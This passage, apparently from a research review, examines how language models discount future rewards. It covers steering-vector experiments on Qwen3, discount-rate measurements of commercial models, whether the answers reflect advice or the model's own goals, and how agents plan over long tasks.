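Most of the change came at long delays. If the direction had only made the model more inclined to say "later", it should have shifted choices by a similar amount at every delay. At ten years, the multiplier was over 56 times higher under short-term steering than under long-term steering. Part of this pattern may reflect the scale, because a multiplier that starts near 1 cannot fall much.

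Finally, Mráz and Shenk steered the model on 180 tasks from TravelPlanner, a test that requires complete itineraries with transport, meals and accommodation. Moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term lowered it, as did very strong steering towards the long term. They don't know which checks changed, and they report random-vector controls only for the two choice tasks, so these results are weak evidence that the direction affects planning.

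### Time, abstractness or urgency

Long-term answers tend to differ from short-term ones in more than time. For example, one of the questions without time words asked about the first priority when a system fails. The short-term answer, to contain the spreading damage, is urgent and concrete, while the long-term answer, to redesign the architecture, is preventive and more abstract. Both Qwen3 studies acknowledge that their directions may capture such differences as well as time.

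The money test makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely, since choosing between $100 now and $500 in a year doesn't involve choosing a more abstract answer. But a general tendency towards caution or strategic thinking could also favour waiting. In the first steering task, the strongest vectors were 36 to 63% as long as the model's hidden states, and changes that large may affect much more than one preference.

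A cleaner test would separate time from abstractness by including questions that pair an abstract short-term answer, such as restoring trust today, with a concrete long-term one, such as replacing a particular pipe in 2045. A direction for time should classify the pipe answer as long-term, while a direction for abstractness should classify it as short-term. Mráz and Shenk also didn't compare steering with telling the model to think further ahead, which might have changed its answers similarly.

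### Discount rates of larger models

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, measured the patience of 16 commercial models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 4.9% for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. To check competence, the researchers told the models which interest rate to apply, and all 15 models tested this way chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Most, particularly the newer ones, were also consistent in the main test. In six models, giving the user one of 36 different names had no significant effect on the rate.

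These results are much more orderly than those for the small Qwen3 models, but they don't establish a general discount rate. The k of 0.0016 for a Claude model on the Kirby questionnaire implies that $100 due in six months is worth about $77 today. At Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of 5.3%, it is worth about $97. Different model versions might explain some of this gap, but the tests also differ in wording and in the rates of return they offer. Fish and colleagues leave open whether their interest rates apply in other contexts.

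Other measurements are less consistent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, but the researchers excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and placed the models towards the patient end of the range. Four of them had a yearly discount factor above 1, which would mean they valued a sum more if it arrived later.

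*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models wait more often as the extra reward grows and less often as the delay grows, as a consistent discounter should. Most didn't follow this pattern, including several that reasoned before answering.

### Advice or the model's own goal

All these tests measure a model's answers to choices about money. The model doesn't receive the money or wait for it. Mráz and Shenk asked what the user should choose, Fish and colleagues asked the model to choose for a user, and the investment prompts cast it as the head of a household. The answers could reflect the model's judgment of what makes good advice, or its prediction of how a person in that role would behave.

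Interest rates of around 5% fit this explanation well. A financial adviser might use a similar rate because the user could invest the $100 in the meantime. A model could learn to do the same from finance books without giving any weight to future outcomes in its own behaviour. Even a model with γ = 0 could recommend waiting ten years if training rewarded good financial advice. Because the ten-year wait is part of the question and the model's own episode may end with its answer, these tests can't show whether it has a beyond-episode goal.

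The effect of roles and instructions also makes it hard to treat the answers as the model's own preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices changed when the prompt encouraged it to focus on the future rather than the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different people and places.

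Some models in that study also took a future-oriented position when they answered as AI decision-makers. Answering in that role is closer to answering about itself, but a model could still be describing how an AI ought to behave. Steering doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a vector might change the advice a model gives without changing any goals it has.

### Agents on long tasks

An agent's actions over many steps would be better evidence, because the agent must deal with the consequences of its early choices. Both Qwen3 studies used single replies, even for travel planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examined language-model agents in environments with fixed rules, where the researchers could follow the effects of each action. The agents reasoned step by step and often chose what looked best at the time. These early choices led to larger problems later, and the agents struggled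 to recover.

This behaviour could come from steep discounting or from limited planning depth, because an agent that doesn't foresee a loss can't take it into account, however patient it is. The researchers added a procedure called FLARE, which makes the agent look ahead explicitly and use estimates of later rewards to choose its next action. Performance improved across several benchmarks and models, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters often did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

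The improvement suggests that the agents' short-sighted choices came at least partly from failing to work out the consequences. But FLARE also changes how an agent weighs the outcomes it finds, so the improvement doesn't measure the agents' discount rates. Researchers could separate poor foresight from steep discounting by telling an agent exactly what each action will lead to and letting it choose. An agent that only lacked foresight should then choose the better long-term result, while one that steeply discounts the future would still take the early reward.
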